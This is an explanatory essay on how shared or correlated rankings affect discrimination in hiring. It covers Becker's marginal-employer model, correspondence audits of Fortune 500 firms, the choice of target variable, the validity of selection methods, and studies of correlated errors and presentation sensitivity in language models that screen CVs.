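The wage gap equals the prejudice of this marginal employer. Suppose ten firms of equal size have d values of $0 an hour, $1, $2, and so on up to $9. If 15% of workers are Black, they fill the first firm and half of the second. The second firm is the marginal one, so the gap is $1, although the average d is $4.50. The tenth employer could become twice as prejudiced without affecting anybody's wage, because no Black worker has to work for him. If 35% of workers were Black, some would have to work for the fourth firm, and the gap would be $3.

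In this example, a shared ranking would narrow the gap only if it undervalued Black workers by less than the marginal employer does. If all ten firms adopted software that undervalued them by the firms' average of $4.50, the gap would rise from $1 to $4.50, because Black workers could no longer avoid the bias. But if Black workers made up 65% of the workforce, the marginal employer would be the seventh, with a d of $6, and the same software would reduce the gap from $6 to $4.50. Differences between employers protect a small minority most, since a few fair employers can hire all of its members.

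Becker's model assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work, while the two-group examples above assume fixed wages and too few jobs for everyone. Becker's model also assumes that workers can find the fair employers. The economist Dan Black showed in 1995 that prejudice can keep wages unequal when searching for a job takes time and money, because workers can't easily leave for a better firm.

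Kenneth Arrow raised the best-known objection in 1972. Prejudiced employers give up profit, so competition should eventually drive them out, and the model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain." Charles and Guryan reply that an employer who closes his firm still has to work somewhere, so if he dislikes working alongside Black people, he may prefer to keep his all-white firm and accept lower profits.

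They also tested the model by comparing white Americans' prejudice with the wage gap between Black and white men in about 45 states, after adjusting for education and experience. They measured prejudice with white respondents' answers to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2004, such as whether they opposed interracial marriage or would refuse to vote for a Black president. To approximate the marginal employer, they used the white resident whose percentile in the prejudice distribution matched the Black share of the workforce. Where 12% of workers are Black, for example, this person is more prejudiced than 12% of white residents.

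A state's racial wage gap was significantly related to prejudice at the margin, but not to average prejudice. Increases of one standard deviation in marginal prejudice were associated with Black wages about 2.8% lower relative to white wages, roughly 23% of the average gap. When Charles and Guryan entered the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of prejudice together, only the 10th mattered. Black wages were also relatively lower in states with larger Black populations, as the model predicts if some workers have to turn to more prejudiced employers. The published version, *Prejudice and Wages* (Charles and Guryan, 2008), attributes a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

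The pattern is hard to explain by a general tendency for Black people to do worse in prejudiced places, because then the most prejudiced residents should matter too. They did seem to matter in politics, since public welfare spending per Black resident was lower in states where the 90th percentile of prejudice was higher, and was unrelated to the 10th percentile. That fits the idea that people can avoid the most prejudiced employers in a market but cannot avoid the results of a vote.

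Still, this is a correlation across some 45 states, and the survey respondents were white residents in general rather than employers. Differences in schooling are an obvious alternative explanation, but Charles and Guryan got much the same results after adding racial gaps in national reading and mathematics scores to the analysis. However, they could not think of any source of random variation in prejudice at one percentile and not another.

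### Where large employers differ

If a few employers do most of the discriminating, applicants can apply elsewhere. To test whether discrimination is concentrated in this way, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, to separate company-wide patterns from the behavior of a single manager. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

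Employers contacted 24% of all applicants. Having a Black name lowered an applicant's chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, and this gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected to be wrong about roughly one of them. These 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

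Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Clothing retailers contacted men 6.1 points less often than women, and two wholesalers of durable goods contacted women 3.4 points less often than men. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly 60% of the contacts lost to sex discrimination.

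The results for sex resemble the market in which five employers favour each group, so copying one company's preferences to all the others could create a large gap where there is none on average. The results for race look more like the common penalty. Kline and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that each of the 108 companies either favoured white names or treated both alike, so there is little sign that any companies favour Black names and could offset the rest.

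The race gap does vary in size between companies, however, so avoiding the worst ones would help. If a fifth of the companies cause half of the lost contacts, the average gap is roughly 5 points among them and 1.3 points among the others. A Black applicant who avoided the worst fifth would face an average penalty more than a third smaller.

To do that, applicants have to know which companies to avoid. Kline and colleagues suggest that many people know which industries prefer men or women and can apply accordingly, while racial discrimination may depend on recruiting procedures that outsiders can't see. In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), Kline, Rose and Walters gave five of 97 companies the worst of four grades. These five contacted white applicants an estimated 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade had very small gaps. The economists planned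 to publish the names after peer review, partly so that job seekers could respond.

Companies that called applicants back from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps. This counts against the idea that more independent judgment is always fairer, because letting one office decide for the whole company is a small-scale version of a shared ranking. Centralisation may not be the cause, since these companies could differ in other ways, but it would narrow the gap if the central office were less biased than the local managers it replaced.

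The experiment measured contacts for entry-level jobs, not hires, and it provides little evidence about shared software. Gaps differed only slightly between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, and Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences they found.

### When employers agree more about one group

A gap between groups can arise even if no employer favours either one. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022, revised December 2025) studies what happens when selectors agree more about one group's members than about the other's. The paper is about colleges and students, but it mentions jobs and shared algorithms as another application.

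Suppose two employers each make offers to 30% of the applicants in each of two groups of 500. Applicants in the first group have personal contacts at both firms, and a manager at each firm judges them separately. Applicants in the second group have no contacts, and both firms rely on the same vendor's score for them. If the managers' judgments are independent, the chance that both firms reject someone in the first group is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 51% get at least one offer. In the second group, the same 30% get both offers and the other 70% get none. As a result, 255 people in the first group get jobs, compared with 150 in the second.

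An auditor who checked the offers from either firm would find an impact ratio of exactly 1. The gap appears only in the count of who ends up with a job. Thirty per cent of each group get an offer from their favourite firm, so the whole gap consists of people in the first group who failed at their favourite firm and passed at the other. Castera and colleagues describe this as an advantage of an independent second chance.

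They proved that, in their model, when selectors agree more about one group's members, more of that group go without a place and fewer of the other group do. The other group benefits because applicants whom every selector wants can still accept only one offer, so selectors have to lower their cutoffs to fill their places. Greater agreement about a group worsens its disadvantage if it already gets lower scores, and can offset or even reverse its advantage if it gets higher scores.

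The gap in the example disappears if both groups are judged in the same way, whether by separate judgments or a shared score. With separate judgments for everyone, each firm would make offers to about 23% of applicants to fill the same 405 jobs, and 40.5% of each group would get a job. A shared score for everyone would also give jobs to 40.5% of each group, and all of them would get their first choice, whereas only about 23% of applicants would get theirs under separate judgments. A shared ranking creates this kind of gap when it covers only people without connections, but not when it covers everybody.

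The general result requires cutoffs to fall whenever agreement about a group increases. Castera and colleagues proved that this always happens with two colleges, and with more colleges if they are the same size and students' preferences are evenly spread. In simulations with three colleges, at least one cutoff rose in 38 of 324 settings (about 12%), but only slightly. Their model is theoretical and does not measure how much employers agree about any real group. Shared software could plausibly cause agreement to differ between groups if its data carried less information about some groups than others.

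### When the hiring manager agrees with the software

Two judges who rank candidates similarly can also undo an attempt to close a gap. Some employers require equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist and then let a manager choose freely from it. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, examined how well this works when software draws up the shortlist.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for a job, and their scores follow the same distribution. To shortlist 15 of each, the software takes the top 21% of the men and the top half of the women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. An unbiased manager then hires ten people from the shortlist. If she judges by exactly the same criteria as the software, she will pick the ten with the highest scores in the original pool, typically seven men and three women, just as she would have without the balanced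 shortlist. If her judgments are unrelated to the software's, she will hire about five of each.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated where real employers fall between these extremes. They had records of 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. The records showed only who passed each stage, so they trained one model to predict recruiters' screening decisions and another to predict managers' decisions after the first interview. They used the predictions as scores, and the two sets had an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation was higher in finance and engineering, where a CV shows more of the relevant skills, and lower in human resources and legal work.

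Parasurama and Ipeirotis then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those the manager selected. In engineering, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. In both cases, the balanced shortlist closed about half the gap between women's share of applicants and 50%. The researchers suggest that software should instead shortlist women and men whom the manager is likely to rate equally highly. In their simulations, this produced more female hires than any other method they tried, with little loss of quality.

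These results are simulated, and the model of managers' decisions was only moderately accurate. The simulations also assume that managers would not change their behaviour if they knew about the rule. The study concerns agreement between software and managers inside one company, rather than agreement between companies.

But the same arithmetic applies to a shared ranking. A vendor could adjust its list so that the top 400 bookkeepers included 200 women and 200 men, and every client would pass an audit of its screening. If the ten employers then filled their 50 jobs with the candidates who had the highest original scores, or used similar criteria, the adjustment would do little to improve women's chances of being hired.

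### Shutting out a whole group

In the most extreme case, every member of a group ends up without work. Using an example of 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each, Hedden and Raghavan show that whether a shared ranking makes this more likely depends on what one knows about the algorithms. They reject the argument that a shared ranking is riskier because one biased algorithm is enough to exclude the group, whereas separate rankings would all have to be biased. They say this argument fails for the same reason that a person can come second everywhere and still not be hired.

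If we know nothing about the rankings and treat them all as equally likely, the risk is the same under both systems. Any ten people are as likely as any other ten to be left over, so the probability for a particular ten is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose ten people from 100, or about one in 17 trillion.

If every available algorithm puts all members of one group or another at the bottom, a shared ranking will always exclude a group, while separate rankings may not. If no algorithm does this, a shared ranking cannot exclude a whole group, but separate rankings still can. Both cases can occur when two firms each hire one person from four candidates, A1 and A2 from one group and B1 and B2 from another.

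| | Firm 1's ranking | Firm 2's ranking | Hired if both use firm 1's ranking | Hired if each uses its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme biases | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B1, B2, A1, A2 | A1, A2 | A1, B1 |
| No extreme bias | A1, B1, B2, A2 | A2, B1, B2, A1 | A1, B1 | A1, A2 |

In the second row, neither firm ranks both members of group B at the bottom, and B1 would get a job if the firms shared either ranking. But when the firms rank separately, neither member of group B gets a job, because each firm's first choice is a different member of group A.

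Hedden and Raghavan say that none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others, and conclude that it is far from clear whether sharing raises the risk. Under either system, employers seem unlikely to exclude an entire racial group or sex. The employers that Kline and colleagues tested discriminated by a few percentage points, far less than if they had ranked every Black applicant last. Smaller gaps are the more realistic concern, and they depend more on the direction of employers' biases than on the number of rankings.

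Extreme bias is more plausible against people who share a trait that nobody monitors, such as a two-column CV. If ten vendors each had an accidental penalty this severe for a different trait, and every employer used the same vendor's list, everyone with the trait it penalised would be excluded by every employer. If ten employers each used a different vendor's list, most people with one of the penalised traits would still have a chance at nine of them.

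A shared ranking has a practical advantage, which Hedden and Raghavan also point out. Its effects can be traced to a single algorithm, while the results of separate rankings depend on many algorithms and on the order in which firms hire. A shared ranking is also easier to correct once someone notices a penalty in it. In the example of the common penalty, removing the penalty from the shared list closes the gap completely. If the ten employers rank separately and one of them removes it, the gap between average applicants falls only from 0.33 to about 0.30.

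## How well employers can say what a good hire is

A mathematical model can assume that every applicant has a true value, but an employer who wants software to estimate that value must first decide what it is. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that employers must define "good" candidates by one specific, measurable property, which data scientists call the target variable. It might be annual sales, a supervisor's rating or the number of months before someone quits. The developer trains a model on records of past employees that include this outcome, to predict it from what is known about each applicant. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to choose, and Barocas and Selbst warned that each choice can affect protected groups differently.

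### Five candidates, two jobs

Suppose a firm has two sales jobs and five candidates, and its software can predict perfectly how each of them would do.

| Candidate | Sales per year | Length of stay | Manager's rating (out of 5) | Total sales before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $500,000 | 10 months | 3.0 | $417,000 |
| Ben | $450,000 | 14 months | 4.6 | $525,000 |
| Carla | $400,000 | 30 months | 4.0 | $1,000,000 |
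| Dev | $300,000 | 48 months | 3.2 | $1,200,000 |
| Ella | $250,000 | 36 months | 4.4 | $750,000 |

If the target is annual sales, Ana and Ben get the jobs. If it is length of stay, Dev and Ella get them. The jobs go to Ben and Ella if the target is the manager's rating, and to Dev and Carla if it is total sales before leaving. Each of the five candidates gets a job under at least one definition of a good hire, but nobody gets one under all four. Better data would not change these results, because the predictions are already perfect.

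A firm's circumstances can narrow what counts as a good hire. If training a new salesperson takes six months, the firm has good reason to care about how long people stay. A firm with clear aims may well have a correct order of candidates, but no single order is correct for ten firms with different aims. If all ten buy a ranking by annual sales, Ella comes last at every one of them, including those whose losses come mostly from staff turnover.

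The choice of target also determines which difficult decisions an employer faces. Evolv, a company whose software predicted which workers would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Distance can correlate with race because of residential segregation, and Evolv left it out. According to Barocas and Selbst, other companies kept it. A firm that had chosen annual sales as its target might never have had to decide whether to use distance.

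Some vendors avoid defining performance. The pymetrics models, for example, predicted how closely applicants resembled a client's current employees. *Fairness accuracy tradeoff myth* argues that such a prediction target is only a proxy for a judgement about who will be a good employee. A model that predicts the target less accurately may therefore still choose better employees.

### How much the target changes the selection

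The five candidates are an extreme case. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of target matters in more realistic data. It used hiring as a motivating example, but its data came from a public dataset that closely imitates a large hospital's health records. The hospital offered extra care to its highest-risk patients and identified them by predicting medical costs. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick White patients, so the software ranked them too low.

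Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared three prediction targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses. They also considered every weighted average of the three predictions. Equally accurate models of the same target can disagree about particular people, as in Creel and Hellman's example of Alice and Juan. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Switching between such models could change the decision for roughly 1% to 2% of patients, while changing the weights on the three targets could change it for nearly 5%. The share of Black patients in the top 3% differed by more than ten percentage points between targets.

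The paper calls a person a stable point if every acceptable model leads to the same decision about them. When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were stable points. In hiring, an applicant whom every reasonable target would reject has little reason to blame the choice of target, and would probably do no better if each employer made its own ranking. Sharing a ranking matters most to people like Ella, whose result depends on which target the vendor picked. Hiring may have more such people than the hospital did, since sales, how long hires stay and ratings may be less closely related than three measures of patients' health and costs.

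### Two supervisors and one worker

Many jobs produce nothing as easy to count as sales, so employers often rely on supervisors' ratings. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples to measure how well supervisors agree about the same worker. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.68 for ordinary workers and 0.57 for managers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that two supervisors comparing the same two workers will disagree about which is better about 27% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

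Researchers had long used a lower estimate of reliability, about 0.52, according to *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. That paper reanalysed two samples and found that who did the rating accounted for more than 49% of the variation in ratings, while workers' general performance accounted for more than 27%. Some of the difference between raters may be real information, because two supervisors can see different parts of someone's work. As with the bookkeepers, some of the apparent error may also reflect fit. Workers' own ratings don't settle how well they perform either, since their correlation with supervisors' ratings was only 0.22 in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*.

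Ratings can also pass on prejudice. Barocas and Selbst point out that if an employer has undervalued its disabled workers, software trained on its records will predict that disabled people perform worse. A vendor that sells this software to nine other firms spreads the first firm's prejudice to all of them.

### How well interviews and tests predict performance

Psychologists measure the validity of a selection method by the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. For years the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues revised these figures in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that most methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The table gives some of the old and new figures from their follow-up article, *Revisiting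 the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column is the average gap between White and Black people's scores, in standard deviations.

| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
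| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Most of the change comes from one statistical correction. Researchers can observe performance only among people a firm has hired, whose scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. A narrower range makes a correlation look weaker, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier work had taken the size of this adjustment from studies that tested applicants before hiring and applied it to every study. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom firms had mostly hired on other grounds, so the correlations in those studies needed little adjustment.

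Several psychologists disagree. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, saw no compelling evidence that the two kinds of study differ in this way. They say ability scores typically vary only about 70% as much among employees as among applicants, too large a difference to ignore. Replying to related criticism in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's team supports the adjustment where researchers have the necessary information, but says they usually lack it. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) called the new ranking of methods "flawed and misleading", partly because it compares adjusted figures with unadjusted ones. Sackett's team answered them in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025).

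The dispute matters most for ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, and estimated the tests' validity at 0.22. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, calls it premature to downgrade the tests and objects that the revised estimates don't control for job complexity.

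Validity also varies widely around the average from one workplace to another. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of cases. One reason may be that researchers define "overall performance" differently. Some include helping colleagues or breaking rules, some use a single rating, and many don't report what supervisors were told to rate. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues had already found in *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (1994) that how well interviews predict depends on whether the outcome is performance, success in training or length of stay.

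### What a validity of 0.4 means for two close candidates

The next table covers 1,000 hypothetical applicants whose scores and later performance both follow a bell curve. It shows the probability that the higher-ranked of two applicants would be the better worker. It includes a validity of 0.51, the old figure for structured interviews and ability tests, so the result does not depend on whether the correction is right.

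| Two applicants | Validity 0.23 | Validity 0.40 | Validity 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 400th and 401st | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ranked 350th and 450th | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| Chosen at random | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Ranked 100th and 900th | 67% | 79% | 86% |

When a score has a validity of 0.4, a difference of one standard deviation in score predicts a difference of only 0.4 standard deviations in performance. Between neighbours in the ranking, other influences on performance matter far more than the difference in score. If ten employers share a list and each reads only the top 400 applications, all ten read the application in 400th place and none reads the one in 401st, although the two applicants are equally likely to be the better worker.

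The ranking is still useful to employers. The 400 top-ranked applicants would perform about 0.39 standard deviations better than the average applicant. They would include about 222 of the 400 people who would perform best, compared with 160 if employers chose at random. But employers who share the list would all miss the same other 178. This happens even without any two-column penalty, because the score is an ordinary, moderately good predictor.

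### Who gets an interview at a Fortune 500 firm

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied how the choice of algorithm changes who gets an interview. They had records of 88,666 applications to a large American firm between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from their CVs, and about 90% of the rest were not hired. The researchers' target was the chance that the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them.

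They compared the recruiters' choices with two algorithms. The first used supervised learning, the usual approach, and picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty by ranking applicants by the top of the plausible range for that chance. Suppose applicants A and B each have a predicted chance of 20%, but A resembles hundreds of past interviewees and B resembles hardly any. The plausible range might be 17% to 23% for A and 5% to 35% for B. The second algorithm would rank B higher and learn more from the interview than it would from interviewing A. Both algorithms updated their predictions as results came in.

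| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected whom the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did. They had the same target and drew on the same firm's applications, but one selected nearly six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants as the other. Choosing a target therefore doesn't determine who should get an interview. If many firms bought the supervised model, they could all interview fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, even though each would hire a larger share of the people it interviewed.

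The algorithms did not select anyone in practice, and the records contain no interview results for applicants the recruiters rejected. Li and colleagues estimated those results from similar applicants who were interviewed. This assumes that the recruiters had no useful information missing from the data, which is plausible because they never met the applicants and saw largely the same details as the data contain. Among applicants who were interviewed, both algorithms' scores predicted who would be hired, while the recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired.

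The more serious limitation is that an applicant counts as good if the firm's own interviewers want her and she accepts the job, so any prejudice at the interview stage becomes part of the definition. Li and colleagues also had performance ratings and promotions for a small number of hires. The algorithms' scores seemed more closely related to both than the scores of a model trained to imitate recruiters, but this evidence is weak.

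*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a company hiring software engineers. An algorithm trained to predict who would pass the interviews overrode the recruiters' decisions in randomly selected cases. Candidates whom only the algorithm chose were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and get an offer than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. The gains came from people without the usual credentials, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants with no referral.

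Cowgill attributes this to the recruiters' inconsistency. They usually rejected such people but sometimes let one through, and these exceptions gave the algorithm evidence that the bias was a mistake. In his model, an algorithm can correct a human bias only if the human decisions are noisy enough. Otherwise it reproduces the bias or makes it worse. A consistent shared ranking would remove the exceptions, so Cowgill's finding adds to Hedden and Raghavan's worry about too little exploration.

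### Deciding what counts after seeing the candidate

Vague standards also let evaluators favour the kind of person they already wanted. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies that tested this. In one, described in the University of California's *Empirically based search practices*, participants assessed an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated, and either a man or a woman. They rated the applicant's strengths, said how much each quality mattered for the job, and decided whether to hire.

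Participants gave men and women the same ratings for the same credentials, but they changed their view of what the job required. They decided that a police chief needed whichever qualities the man had, and they favoured women in the same way for a job stereotyped as female. Each evaluator could sincerely say that he had chosen on merit. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

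These were laboratory studies, and attitudes to women in policing may have changed since 2005. *Creative destruction in science* (2020) revisited gender discrimination in hiring as part of a replication project. The original experiments are better evidence that people can redefine merit, and that a prior commitment can stop them, than of how often people do this now or whom it favours.

Structured interviews, like prior commitments, give interviewers less freedom to decide afterwards what mattered, because they ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers by the same rules. In the revised figures, structured interviews predict performance about twice as well as unstructured ones and have a smaller racial gap. These figures combine many separate studies, so structure may not explain all of the difference, but they give little support to the idea that unstructured interviews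 are fairer.

Uniform criteria can still put one group at a disadvantage. An ability test treats everyone identically, yet it has the largest racial gap in the table. Sackett and colleagues calculated how much validity a set of six methods would lose without the test. With the old figures, validity fell from 0.66 to 0.46, a strong argument for keeping the test. With the new ones, it falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. It is also not enough for a firm to announce that it rewards merit, because a general promise leaves evaluators as free as before to decide what merit is. Castilla and Benard (2010) ask whether inequality persists partly because of efforts to reward merit, and note that organisations often adopt practices for symbolic reasons.

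### When vagueness helps applicants

Vagueness about what makes a good hire helps Ella if one firm decides that it needs high sales and another that it needs people who stay, and both decide before they see her application. It hurts the female candidate for police chief because the evaluator chooses his criteria after seeing her application, and applying elsewhere helps her little if most evaluators prefer men.

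Committing to criteria in advance, as Uhlmann and Cohen propose, would work just as well if each employer chose different criteria, because it requires only that an evaluator treat all applicants alike. The validity research also gives firms a reason to choose their own criteria. Sackett and colleagues found that the best predictors tend to be specific to the job, such as structured interviews and job knowledge tests, and they see this as an argument for custom-designed selection over off-the-shelf products. Smaller firms may not be able to afford custom design.

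However, deciding in advance what counts as a good bookkeeper would not have prevented the two-column penalty, because the penalty did not come from anyone's idea of a good bookkeeper. Even an employer with a careful definition would still have to check which features the software was using to identify good candidates.

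## What controlled tests and surveys show

An employer can find out which features its software relies on by changing one feature at a time and comparing the scores. Researchers have run larger tests of this kind, giving the same applicants to many models or changing how a CV looks but not the facts in it. Since the applicants stay the same, differences in the results must come from the models or from the change. Most of the recent tests use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which employers increasingly use to read CVs.

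### Training on the same data

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues ran an early test of their component-sharing hypothesis, the idea that systems with more parts in common fail more of the same people. They divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the models failed independently. A ratio above 1 means more shared failures than chance would produce.

The main experiments used credit and census data, not job applications. With the census records, the researchers trained three models to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on its own random sample of the same population. Sharing the training data usually raised the ratio, but in some runs it made no difference or lowered it. Average error rates were almost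 the same either way, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so models can keep failing the same people without producing any racial pattern.

The results for base models were less consistent. In one test, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models built on a shared base model had fewer failures in common than models trained only on the photographs, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the base model's much larger training set kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the photo collection. If so, a vendor with few records of its own might avoid learning some accidental patterns by starting from a widely shared base model.

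### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

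Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Employers who buy from rival vendors may therefore get less independent judgement than they expect, and perhaps even less as models improve. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, which could make capable models agree for reasons unrelated to their training.

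Kim and colleagues then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of these pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. For two such models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the correlation was about 0.74. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings. If a person rated a pair too low, every model that rated it correctly will appear to have rated it too high.

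### Twenty firms and sixty applicants

Using these ratings, Kim and colleagues simulated job markets in which every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all the firms used one model, they interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants at random, the share with no interview was about 6% with ten firms and 0.3% with twenty. When twenty firms used a variety of language models, the share was about 20%. It was somewhat higher when the firms used only one company's models, or only the newest model from each of the five companies.

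The gap between 20% and 0.3% overstates the harm, because it includes agreement about unsuitable applicants. Twenty firms with completely independent errors would reject nearly the same share of applicants everywhere as in the simulation. If their scores depend equally on true ability and on error, as in the earlier example with ten employers, and each firm interviews its top quarter, about 21% of applicants get no interview. Weak applicants are rejected everywhere because most firms correctly see that they are weak. The 20% figure alone therefore can't show how many applicants lost out through a shared mistake. The correlated errors in the CV ratings suggest that some did.

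Kim and colleagues also simulated markets in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm, so the number of people without work could hardly change. The results mostly matched Peng and Garg's theory. When all firms used the same randomly chosen model, they hired fewer of the applicants whom the human raters had scored highest, but the applicants they hired got jobs they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

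However, the firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though these agreed with one another more than randomly selected models did. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of development at which models come to agree. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and answer usefully. Bone and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different provider. For each of 76 occupations, they generated ten pairs of candidates and had every model choose whom to interview. They repeated each choice with one candidate's name and graduation date changed to signal a different race, sex or age, for a total of 121,600 choices per version of each model.

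The rate of systemic exclusion across the ten models was 5.6% for the base versions and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Much of the added agreement probably concerned skills and college majors, since the post-trained models were better at matching candidates to vacancies. That helps employers and strong applicants, but it leaves weaker applicants with fewer models that might pick them by luck. The post-trained versions also chose older applicants 3.6 percentage points less often than the base versions, and eight of the ten models showed this drop. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, and Bone and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to age. This resembles the market in which every employer applies the same penalty and using several models gives little protection.

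Real labour markets differ from these simulations in ways that could increase or reduce exclusion. Employers write their own job descriptions and instructions, set their own cutoffs and may have a recruiter review the list, all of which could make their decisions less alike. A vendor that reuses an applicant's results for several clients, as pymetrics did, makes those clients' decisions more alike. Applicants also choose where to apply, and may rewrite a CV after a few rejections. A simulation can't show how many employers use similar models or what happens to the people they reject. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues used application records to study how often real employers reject the same people.

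### One candidate, five CVs

Models could agree about applicants because they all respond to something irrelevant. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much a CV's presentation matters when its content stays the same. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each.

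Each candidate had a CV in bullet points and four other versions of it: one with padding, one in paragraphs, one in the polished style of AI-written prose, and one with jumbled text. The jumbled version imitated what can happen when software extracts text from a formatted page, such as one with two columns. A program checked whether each version kept the same facts, and 505 of the 510 CVs passed.

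Chen and Xiao had each model score one CV at a time, then compared the scores of candidates for the same job. Changing both candidates' CVs to the same new style altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was the best at ranking stronger candidates above weaker ones, with 78% of such pairs ranked correctly, but a new style still altered 29.6% of its comparisons. For another model, Qwen2.5, jumbled text altered 47% of comparisons, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and padding 25%.

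Some changes corrected an earlier error, so an altered comparison is not necessarily a mistake. The count also includes changes from a tie to a preference, and in a fifth of the original pairs both candidates were at the same level. All the models were small, with about two to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may be more consistent.

With simple keyword matching, only 4% to 5% of comparisons changed, but the stronger candidate came first less than half the time. The test also favored this method because the new versions kept many of the same phrases.

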